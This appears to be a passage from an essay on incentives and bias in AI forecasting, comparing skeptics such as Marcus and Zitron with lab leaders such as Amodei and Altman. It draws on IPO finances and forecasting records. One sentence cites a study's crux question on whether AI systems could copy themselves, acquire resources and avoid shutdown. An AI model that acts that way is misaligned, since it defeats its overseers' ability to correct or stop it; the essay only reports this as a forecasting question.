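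Marcus has come close to admitting that a forecast of his failed. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he said that in hindsight he "wrote the essay too soon", but the reason he gave was that the world wasn't ready for it. He conceded that he hadn't anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work. He also counted one more huge advance since 2022, and said he had been agnostic at the time about how many there would be.

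Marcus's main claim has stayed the same, but he has dropped the part that was easiest to check. Someone could have shown by 2023 that scaling hadn't yet run out. Refuting the claim that scaling alone won't produce AGI would require producing AGI that way, and nobody may ever try, because the leading companies now use so many other techniques as well. We'd expect this behavior from someone with a reputation to protect, but also from someone tired of being misquoted. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus says that his campaign against scaling "nearly cost me my career", and someone who came that close to losing his career over a claim will naturally want to explain what he meant by it.

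### Zitron stops giving dates

Zitron has openly moved away from dated forecasts. Luu found that after a run of failed predictions, Zitron stood by his prediction but wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". He preferred to say what would have to happen for the bubble to burst. After that, according to Luu, he made fewer dated forecasts and many more that nobody could prove false. Luu wonders whether this was a reaction to being wrong so often.

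Zitron gave a plausible reason for listing conditions instead of a date. Economists are much better at identifying a fragile company than at saying when it will fail, so a list of conditions can be more informative than a date. But the list is only informative if the conditions might not occur. Luu discusses Zitron's forecast that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI expected to spend more than it earned, so one or the other was nearly certain, and the forecast gave readers almost no information about whether OpenAI was doomed.

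Collins reports that experts who began Tetlock's study confident in their forecasting sounded by the end like radical skeptics about whether forecasting was worth anything. Zitron hasn't gone nearly that far, and still forecasts a collapse with great confidence. In January 2026 he said that AI models were basically the same as a year earlier, but Luu says that by the middle of the year he had admitted limited improvement.

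A forecaster can keep making predictions for decades after failures like these. The biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968 and warned in 1970 that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct within ten years. In 1971 he said he would take even money that England wouldn't exist in 2000. He later admitted that he would have lost the bet but added that the English were "having all kinds of problems". In 2015 he said he would now use even more apocalyptic language, and he was still predicting a crisis in the years before his death in 2026.

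Kurzweil has been just as persistent in his optimism, despite failures such as his 2001 prediction of unlimited lifespans by 2011. Persisting with a forecast is a fault only when the evidence counts against that particular forecast. Kurzweil has also predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level in 2029. Most experts thought this absurd at the time, and far fewer do now. If he had abandoned all his forecasts after some failed, he would have given up one that may turn out to be roughly right.

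### Skeptics who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had at least as much reputation at stake as Marcus. His 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* led many people to study AI. In it, he guessed that any program able to beat every human at chess would also be generally intelligent. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Hofstadter still expected human-level AI to be very far away for decades afterwards.

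In a 2023 interview, Douglas Hofstadter said that he had been wrong to think it would take hundreds of years for a machine to come close to a human mind. LLMs had convinced him that it might happen soon. He found this traumatic and said that his most basic beliefs were collapsing. He offered none of the excuses that Philip Tetlock heard from forecasters whose predictions had failed. He was still willing to criticise what LLMs produced, and that July, in *The Atlantic*, he described an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice as a poor imitation of how he thinks and writes.

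Hofstadter had no AI company or newsletter that depended on his being right, so his reversal cost him less money than a similar one would cost LeCun or Zitron. It also brought him a good deal of attention, including a *New York Times* column about his change of mind. Prendergast and Stole's theory leaves out this reward for famous converts. An unknown professor who changed his mind about AI in 2023 wouldn't have made the news. But a skeptic may get this reward only once, and a writer with paying subscribers can't be sure that the people who admire his honesty will replace the ones who leave.

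François Chollet had a company at stake. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. Most people found the puzzles fairly easy, but LLMs did very badly. In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years by drawing so much of the field's money and attention to LLMs. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the puzzles within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet announced the result himself and called it a surprising and important advance.

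A month later he and Mike Knoop launched Ndea, a company that uses neural networks to guide a search for programs that solve a problem. Although this gave him a financial reason to belittle LLMs, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he had shortened his AGI forecast from about ten years to about five. He explained that the newest models could adapt to problems they hadn't seen before, which he had long said was the main thing missing.

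Chollet's response to o3 is a good example of how to revise a forecast. He had published a test years earlier, so when o3 did well on it he had to either accept the result or say that his test was bad. He has since released harder versions, which invites the complaint that he is moving the goalposts, but he changed his forecast date as well as his test. Even so, the revision wasn't entirely against his interests, because a company like his that wants to build AGI may find it easier to attract investors if AGI seems close. He also suspected that o3 searched for solutions in roughly the way he favours, so he could see its success as partly a success for his ideas.

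Marcus has also praised an LLM company's product. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software, and called it impressive and possibly game-changing. This should count in his favour, because a skeptic who only wanted to please readers who think AI is useless would be unlikely to have written it.

However, Marcus (2026) presented Claude Code's success as a victory for himself, calling it "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001" in a May post. After the tool's source code leaked, he pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it a huge set of IF-THEN rules with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and "isn't better because of scaling". Less than a year earlier, he had linked GPT-5's disappointing reception to the same 2022 essay,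 according to *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

The leaked code shows that Claude Code contains a great deal of ordinary programming, but not how much of the tool's ability comes from it. Marcus himself wrote in 2022 that virtually all the world's software manipulates symbols, so any LLM that people use through an app will have symbolic code around it. To find out where the improvement came from, researchers would have to compare older and newer models under the same conditions.

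### When both sides try to persuade each other

In a study published in 2024, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, tested whether people change their minds more readily when they have to spend a long time with the best arguments against them. They recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100. The 11 who were concerned were all experts in AI or related risks. Most of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The skeptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, which is different from expecting AI to stall.

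The participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each reading, arguing and making forecasts. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of a catastrophe was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%, so the concerned group still thought it more than 150 times as likely. Neither group had moved substantially toward the other. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

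They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that settling it would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider range of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

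Tetlock (2025) and his colleagues later published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The study was small and tested how people respond to arguments, whereas Marcus and Zitron had to respond to events. But most of the superforecasters had no AI newsletter or rival company to protect, and they hardly changed their views either. A prominent skeptic who won't change his mind may be protecting his reputation, or he may just have a view of how the world works that no single argument or new model is likely to alter.

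## How skeptics' stakes compare with those of lab leaders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its offer price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and left each of its seven founders with shares worth roughly $20 billion. No prominent skeptic is known to own anything close to that, so skeptics' financial incentives look tiny next to those of lab leaders, meaning the heads and founders of companies that build the most advanced models. But money is only one of at least six ways to compare the two groups, and it may not be the most important.

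| | Lab leaders | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Size in money | About $19.7 billion in shares for Dario Amodei; very little OpenAI stock for Sam Altman | An undisclosed part of AMI Labs for LeCun; perhaps tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a year from a popular newsletter |
| Size relative to income and standing | Nearly all of Amodei's fortune, though he would stay rich without it | Anything from a side income to a whole living, and often most of a public reputation |
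| Outcome or statement | Mostly the outcome, though bold statements help to raise money and hire | Mostly the statement, except for founders |
| Direction | Toward rapid progress, which warnings of danger can also suggest | Toward failure for LLMs, but not toward AI being unimportant |
| Cost of a public change of mind | Falling shares, departing staff and contracts that still need paying | Lost readers and standing, partly offset by the attention that converts get |
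| How soon anyone can check | Every quarter for revenue, much longer for AGI | The same, when the forecast has a date |

### What lab leaders own

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated that each founder held about 1.4% of the company, using the prospectus Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public. Amodei, the chief executive, sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million before tax. His remaining 237.3 million shares were worth $19.7 billion at the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each in record IPO*. International Business Times' *Dario Amodei Net Worth* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Anthropic stock made up $21.6 billion of his $21.8 billion net worth, and that he had lost $2.17 billion in a single day.

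All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If Amodei does so, his stake at the offer price falls to about $3.9 billion. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the prospectus calls the pledges voluntary and revocable. The founders also jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each could give away 98% of his or her stock and still have a say in how those votes are cast. Keeping the pledge would therefore make Amodei much less rich but not much less powerful. Power could easily be the bigger incentive for someone who thinks he is building the most important technology in history.

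Altman, by contrast, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, with Marcus testifying beside him, that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance and that he had no equity in the company. In the conversation that 龙 published, Marcus complains that Altman left out an indirect holding through Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to run and that owned part of OpenAI. Altman told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that he had a small amount through an old Y Combinator fund, that it was insignificant to him, and that he had sold another indirect holding. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Reuters reported that he would receive no shares.

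Altman has investments outside OpenAI. *The Wall Street Journal* estimated them at $2.8 billion or more in June 2024, and some were in companies that did business with OpenAI, such as Reddit. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said that Altman had been open about them and had followed the company's rules. As far as anyone has reported, Altman owns far less of OpenAI than Amodei owns of Anthropic, but his forecasts of AGI have been about as bold. If shares were the main motive for such forecasts, we'd expect the two men's to differ more. Altman may be motivated by power, fame or his other investments, or he may believe what he says.

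Among the skeptics, only LeCun has a stake of the same general kind. His share of AMI Labs isn't public, but even if he owned the whole company, valued at about $4.5 billion, he would have less than a quarter of what Amodei holds. Newsletter writers' stakes are much smaller. CBS News repeats an estimate that the typical Anthropic employee could be worth more than $40 million after the listing. A newsletter earning $294,000 a year, the middle figure in the earlier illustration of what Zitron's list might earn, would take 136 years to bring in $40 million.

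### Why more money need not mean more bias

People get less out of each extra dollar as they get richer, so Amodei isn't necessarily thousands of times as biased as a newsletter writer. Economists often represent the benefit of money as the logarithm of what someone can spend, so that losing half of that amount hurts equally at any level of wealth.

Suppose a founder with $19.7 billion says something discouraging about AI and his shares fall by 1%. He loses $197 million, or −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.01 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that a writer who lives on $294,000 a year changes her mind and loses half her subscribers. She loses $147,000 a year, or ln(2) ≈ 0.69 on the same scale. The founder's loss in dollars is more than 1,300 times her loss in a year, but her loss on the logarithmic scale is about 69 times his. The logarithmic scale is only an assumption about how people value money, and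 some billionaires plainly care a lot about their next billion. Still, the calculation shows how the smaller stake could put more pressure on the person who has it. Zitron, who says his public relations firm is doing very well, would be under less pressure than this writer.

A large holding also gives its owner a financial reason to avoid self-deception. If Amodei privately came to think that progress was about to stop, he could save billions by selling early. He sold only 1.4% of his shares in the offering, which is consistent with sincere optimism but isn't strong evidence of it, since founders who sell a lot frighten other investors.

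Experiments show that bias can arise with almost no money at stake. For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and her colleagues gave people the same file on a lawsuit in which a man injured in a motorcycle accident wanted $100,000. Each participant played the plaintiff or the defendant for a few real dollars and predicted what a judge would award. Among participants who knew their side before they read the file, plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants. The gap was about $6,900 when participants learned their side only after reading.

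People who had been on a side for a few minutes, with only a few dollars at stake, already forecast in their own favour. This makes it hard to believe that a modest stake is too small to matter. Bias is also unlikely to grow in proportion to the stake, because a few dollars came with a gap of $18,500, and a stake a billion times larger couldn't make that gap a billion times wider.

The timing result gives some support to people on both sides who say that their beliefs came first. Marcus and LeCun doubted neural language models before they had companies to protect. Likewise, Amodei and three other Anthropic founders co-wrote OpenAI's January 2020 paper on scaling laws a year before they started Anthropic. All of them read the early evidence before they took a side, but they have read everything since as committed partisans, and most of the evidence about LLMs is from after 2020.

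### Changing one's mind with a company to run

A lab leader who decided that LLMs had reached their limits would have trouble saying so. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the prospectus, reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts. That averages at least $45 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was $35 billion. The company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it wouldn't fail immediately, but it needs to keep growing.

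thezvi also reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning in the prospectus that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't. An announcement that this wasn't going to work would hurt thousands of employees as well as the person making it. Loyalty to colleagues might therefore keep a lab leader optimistic even if he had already given all his own shares away. LeCun would face the same problem on a smaller scale at AMI Labs, while Marcus or Zitron could change his mind without putting a large workforce out of a job.

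Small revisions are easier for both groups. A lab leader who pushes an AGI forecast back by two years can say that the goal hasn't changed, and investors may hardly notice. A skeptic can admit that the latest model is better than expected and keep most of their readers. The pressure on both to hold their position is greatest when the evidence calls for a complete reversal, which is the announcement outsiders would most like to hear.

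The risk of lawsuits also affects what a company says. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic effectively put its potential market at $40 trillion, by estimating the value of all the world's knowledge work in 2025. That number makes sense only if AI can eventually do much of this work. But International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* counts about 94 pages of risks in the same prospectus, including a warning that revenue won't keep growing at comparable rates. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to disclose these risks. Nobody can sue Marcus for a bad essay, or Amodei for most of what he says about AGI on a podcast. Statements from either side usually deserve more weight when the speaker would be penalized for a false one.

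### Amodei's call to slow down

Lab leaders gain when people expect rapid progress. Investors will pay $1.5 trillion for a company with $35 billion in revenue only if they expect it to become far bigger, and ambitious engineers want to work where they expect breakthroughs. Yet on 12 September 2026, with Anthropic's listing approaching, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make AI safer.

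Publishing this before a share sale looks reckless for someone who cares mainly about money. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* pointed out that the banks running the sale might have had to lower the valuation or postpone the listing. A 10% cut from the offer price would have cost Amodei about $2 billion.

Critics see a commercial benefit for Dario Amodei in regulating or slowing AI. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* concedes that some of his intentions may be benevolent, but argues that regulation would protect Anthropic because large companies can afford to comply with rules that would strangle a start-up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that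 Amodei was very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

Publishing the essay is evidence that Amodei really fears his own technology only if it would have hurt a lab leader who wanted only profit more than it helped him. The essay proposed that the whole industry slow down together. If rivals refused, Anthropic could carry on, and thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that it wouldn't pace development alone. If rivals agreed, Anthropic would keep its lead. A profit-seeker who was ahead could accept either result, so his only serious risk was frightening investors. Anthropic later priced its shares above the expected range of $70 to $78, but the price might have been higher without the essay, and Amodei couldn't have known in September how the sale would go.

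Anthropic's decision to delay its own training is better evidence. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei published a second essay announcing that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

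Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is harsher, noting that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, and the company had released new models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so we can't tell how investors judged the delay. The newsletter does accept that something was postponed, since lying about it in a prospectus would be dangerous.

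Anthropic probably does give up some money for safety, and the September essay on its own shows very little about Amodei's motives. But his motives for wanting a slowdown, which is a view about policy, are separate from any bias in his forecasts. The essay forecasts that AI is advancing extremely fast, partly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and that forecast suits a company about to sell shares. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likewise wrote that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace". Only a forecast of disappointing progress would have gone against his interests.

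### Critics who need AI to be powerful

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's hype about its product but predicts harm instead of benefits. For example, a company says its software can read people's emotions and a critic warns that feelings will no longer be private, but neither checks whether the software works. Vinsel thought academics had a professional interest in such criticism, because a frightening technology attracts grants and audiences to the people who study its dangers.

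The term "criti-hype" doesn't fit most of the skeptics discussed here. Bender and Hanna attack the industry's claims about what AI can do, and Marcus thinks LLMs are dangerous because they fail so often. The term fits much better for a critic who says that AI will soon take nearly everybody's job and that we must resist it. Like a lab leader, that critic benefits when people believe AI is powerful. Amodei's essays partly fit because they combine great claims for the technology with great fears about it, although he has far more access to evidence than Vinsel's typical critic.

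Even a skeptic who expects a stall needs the public to stay interested in AI. A crash would prove Zitron right and might bring him a burst of new readers, but after a few years they would probably want to read about something else. He may gain more from predicting a crash than from the crash itself. Commercial skeptics also have a reason to make AI sound important, because a bubble is only frightening if it is big enough to hurt the rest of the economy.

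Many of the academics who might referee between skeptics and lab leaders depend on the industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared this to the way tobacco companies once paid for research to look responsible and influence which questions scientists asked.

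Academic researchers' dependence on companies has deepened since then, and now includes access to models and computing power. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024. A professor who wants to study the best systems often has to ask their makers for access or computing time, and may therefore hesitate to call those systems a dead end.

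None of these figures show that funding makes academics more optimistic, because the studies didn't compare forecasts. A lack of money could also encourage skepticism, since researchers at a university laboratory that can't afford to train a giant model have a reason to hope that clever, inexpensive ideas will matter more than size. LeCun, a professor, and Marcus, a retired one, both make versions of that argument. Industry money might affect what academics work on more than what they predict, if it draws them into studying LLMs whether or not they think LLMs will lead to AGI.

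### Which claims are harder to refute

The risk of being proved wrong about AI depends much more on how a prediction is worded than on whether a skeptic or a lab leader makes it. People who defend lab leaders sometimes say, with some truth, that the leaders at least take this risk. If someone predicts AGI by 2027 and it doesn't come, everyone can see that he was wrong, whereas someone who says that AI is stalling can say it forever.

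Marcus has forecast that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. That is the opposite of "AGI by the end of 2027", so the same outcome settles both. They differ only in when they can be proved wrong. AGI could arrive next month and refute Marcus, while the optimist can't be wrong until the deadline, so the skeptic takes the greater risk until then.

Both forecasts also depend on what counts as AGI, which is so vague that a firm date doesn't make them much easier to test. If a company announces AGI in December 2027, optimists will point to everything the system can do and Marcus will point to its mistakes. Lab leaders also hedge their dates. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but might take much longer, and nothing that happens in 2026 could refute that.

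The claim that AI is stalling has a different weakness, because it will often seem true even when it's false. Suppose important new models appear at random, once every four months on average, and this rate never changes. The chance of waiting at least six months for the next one is *e* to the power of −6/4, or about 22%. With around nine such models in three years, we should expect about two waits that long. Someone who announces a stall during each wait will have fresh evidence both times, although the rate hasn't changed. To make the claim refutable, a skeptic would have to name a measure, a period and an amount, such as a gain of less than five points on a particular test within a year.

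The slogan "AI is stalling" is harder to refute than "AGI by 2027", mainly because it has no deadline. But many skeptics make more specific claims. In the conversation with Marcus, the investor Jim Chanos, whose firm is known for betting that shares will fall, forecast that the return on new investment at even the best-placed cloud companies will fall below their cost of capital by mid-2027. His forecast depends on the current decline continuing, which anyone with the accounts can also check. Marcus said in the same conversation, without giving a date, that OpenAI might become the WeWork of AI, referring to the office company whose valuation collapsed when it tried to go public.

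Commercial forecasts should now become easier to check, because Anthropic is a listed company and has to publish its results every quarter. While it was private, outsiders might have argued for years about who was winning. thezvi quotes Marcus as seeing no "chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its projections, and says he would bet against anyone who offered odds that matched Marcus's confidence.

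## What the forecasting records show

If incentives bias forecasts, skeptics should err toward pessimism and lab leaders toward optimism. There is now a fair amount of evidence to test this, including two outside audits of skeptics, a bet, a scorecard that one skeptic has kept since 2018, and a fall in AI shares in November 2026. The skeptics' forecasts have been much less accurate about what AI can do than about what AI companies are worth.

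### How an interest would show up

Anyone checking a forecasting record should choose the forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out, because a list of famous blunders can make almost anybody look foolish. Each forecast also needs a date and an outcome that anyone could look up.

The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts given as probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Easy forecasts can hide a bad miss. If a commentator makes ten predictions with complete certainty, and nine that could hardly fail come true but a bold one doesn't, her average is 0.1. That is far better than 0.25, even though the bold prediction,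 the only one anyone cared about, got the worst possible score of 1.

The Brier score ignores the direction of errors, so testing whether a skeptic's stake biases her forecasts also requires the signed error, which is the forecast minus the result. Suppose she expects the best model to score 40 on some test next year and it scores 70. Her signed error is −30. If many such errors average well below zero, she leans toward pessimism, but others may have too. If equally expert people with nothing at stake expected 50, their error was −20, and her stake could explain only the remaining 10 points.

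Forecasting errors are also correlated. Someone who believes that LLMs have stopped improving will predict disappointing products, weak demand and bankruptcies. If that belief is wrong, a dozen forecasts can fail together, and those failures are closer to one mistake than to twelve separate ones.

### Luu's review of Zitron

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that were unfalsifiable or nearly tautological. He also dropped some that ChatGPT had misread, generally in a way that would have made Zitron look wrong. He found Zitron "wrong on roughly everything" among the predictions that had come due.

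Google forecast that its Gemini assistant would reach 500 million users by the end of the year. Zitron called the number so unrealistic that Sundar Pichai should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company", partly because an outside estimate showed fewer people using Facebook. In 2025, Meta's revenue grew by 22% to $201 billion, and its operating profit grew by 20%. Zitron also said that Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion.

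Luu's method has weaknesses. He can't show that ChatGPT's list was representative, and ChatGPT is made by OpenAI, the company Zitron attacks most, though nothing suggests that this biased the list. Luu did the scoring alone, after four hours' sleep, and expects his review to contain several errors. He has already corrected one, after a reader pointed out that a forecast he had applied to GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. Zitron rarely gives probabilities, so Luu guessed them from his tone and rated some forecasts as more than 99.9999% certain. Those guesses may be too high, since a writer who says that someone should be fired may only be exaggerating for effect.

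Luu did, however, give good marks to the programmer Steve Yegge's predictions and bad marks to those of a group of famous futurists, many of them wildly optimistic. Better sampling is unlikely to show that Zitron has a good record.

In nearly all of these errors, Zitron predicted failure, which is what his readers pay to hear about. But many of them also depend on his belief, which he argued for in 2024, that hallucinations were about as rare as they would ever get and so AI's performance had reached its ceiling. Anyone who sincerely believed that would have expected most of the other failures he predicted.

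Juho Snellman, whom Luu quotes with approval, goes further and says that the bias in Zitron's errors makes them "pretty clearly intentional deception". The direction of the errors doesn't establish intent, and one of Luu's own examples is evidence against it. Zitron used a spreadsheet to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion and suggested that something was wrong with the company's figures. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that the spreadsheet left out the first ten days of February and counted two months in the autumn as one. It also counted the first ten days of March twice, which raised the total, although a lower total would have helped Zitron's argument. Someone faking the numbers would be unlikely to do that, so carelessness is the likelier explanation, though Zitron says that he takes "great pains to know subjects well".

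### Marcus, scored by machines and by himself

Marcus has published so much that checking all of it by hand would take months, so Dave Goldblatt used language models. His *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* covers 474 newsletter posts from May 2022 onward, from which the models extracted 2,218 claims they classified as testable. Claude assessed each claim as of 2 March 2026. In a separate check, ChatGPT compared groups of claims with what AI companies had published about their own products.

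Goldblatt concluded that Marcus is right more often than wrong on checkable claims, and most accurate about specific technical faults. In a Hacker News discussion preserved on the mirror site frontpage, he reported that the models rated 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. He also said that the claims about deep learning hitting a wall fared worst against the evidence.

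No human verified any of these verdicts. When a reader asked why Claude had marked a particular claim as supported, Goldblatt admitted that the dataset records no reasons or sources. Other readers found opinions and trivial remarks among the supported claims, such as the remark that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Someone who makes a hundred true remarks about hallucinations in support of a prediction of collapse will have a very good average even if there is no collapse. One reader suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim counts for less when its author used it to support a false one.

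Using models as judges is risky. Lenz Research, a fact-checking firm, asked five language models to give each of 1,000 claims one of four verdicts. All five agreed on only a third of the claims, so at least one model was wrong on each of the others. On 34% of the claims, at least two models gave verdicts two or more steps apart on the four-step scale. Goldblatt's totals may still be roughly right if the models' mistakes cancel out, but the mistakes won't cancel out if the models err in the same direction, as they might well do when judging claims about their own faults.

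The bubble claims were scored in early March 2026, before AI shares peaked and then fell. A model would probably have rated the same claims more favorably in late November.

Marcus also scores his own predictions, and by his count 16 of the 17 he made with high confidence for 2025 came true. He cites several, including that AGI wouldn't arrive, that AI agents would remain unreliable and that few AI companies apart from Nvidia would make a profit. His list also included the prediction that copyright lawsuits against AI companies would continue, which hardly anybody would have disputed. If an ordinary informed person would have given each of the 17 a 95% chance, we'd expect about 16 to come true without any special insight. Some were harder than that, and he was right about AGI when Elon Musk was publicly predicting the opposite. But we can learn little from the score until someone compares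 it with what other people expected at the time.

Marcus deserves more credit for making a bet. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks for AI to attempt by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

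At those odds, the bet is better evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's. If *p* is the probability that AI succeeds, Marcus's side expects to gain 20,000 × (1 − *p*) − 2,000 × *p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below about 91%. He could have accepted even if he thought AI would probably do all eight tasks. At the end of 2025, Marcus judged that no system had done more than four of the tasks, and that perhaps none had done any. The width of that range suggests that the judges will have some disagreements to settle in 2027.

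### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. Many of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he is wrong if it happens sooner. In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

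He scores his own predictions, so some leniency is likely. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers were already working on it. He counts LLMs as that next big thing and the prediction as correct, though a stricter scorer could object that LLMs are deep learning. He admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and that he was lucky with the date.

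Still, Brooks's record doesn't fit the theory that skeptics err toward pessimism because they profit from it. People thought he was very pessimistic in 2018, but by his own account he mostly erred by expecting too much. That is closer to the mistake one would expect from someone who has founded several robot companies. He mostly forecasts the spread of machines through the physical world, which has been slower than progress in software, so a similar temperament could have produced a much worse record on LLMs.

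### Lab leaders under the same test

Nobody has audited a lab leader's AI forecasts the way Luu audited Zitron's. Critics remember the misses and companies advertise the successes, so these three examples can show how the test works but not what a full audit would find.

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant. That October, he said the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it works with. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with 90% by the previous autumn. The share at software companies in general was presumably lower.

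Amodei expected too much too soon, which is the kind of error one would expect from someone who holds shares in Anthropic. But he was right to expect a very large increase, since AI's share of Anthropic's code had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anyone who had predicted in March 2025 that AI would still be writing a tenth of the company's code a year later would probably have been further from the truth than he was.

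Musk has repeatedly pushed back his date for AI surpassing humans. In July 2020 he said AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong, and Musk didn't accept. In January 2026 Musk moved the date to the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. All these errors so far favour his AI company, xAI, but he made the first one three years before he founded it in 2023, when his main interest in AI was Tesla's driving software.

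Gemini exceeded Pichai's user forecast by 250 million, which makes his forecast right and Zitron's wrong. But Google can put Gemini into products that billions of people already use, so its forecast was also a plan. Luu credits this point to Dennis Snell, who noted that Zitron himself had accused Google of forcing AI into everything. Lab leaders can work to make their predictions come true, which skeptics who forecast failure usually can't do.

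### Did capabilities stall?

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a capabilities index that combines results from many tests into one scale. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models that took different tests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8, and the best model of December 2024, OpenAI's o1, a score of 142.3. By September 2026 the best score was 167, for GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose by about 16 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21.

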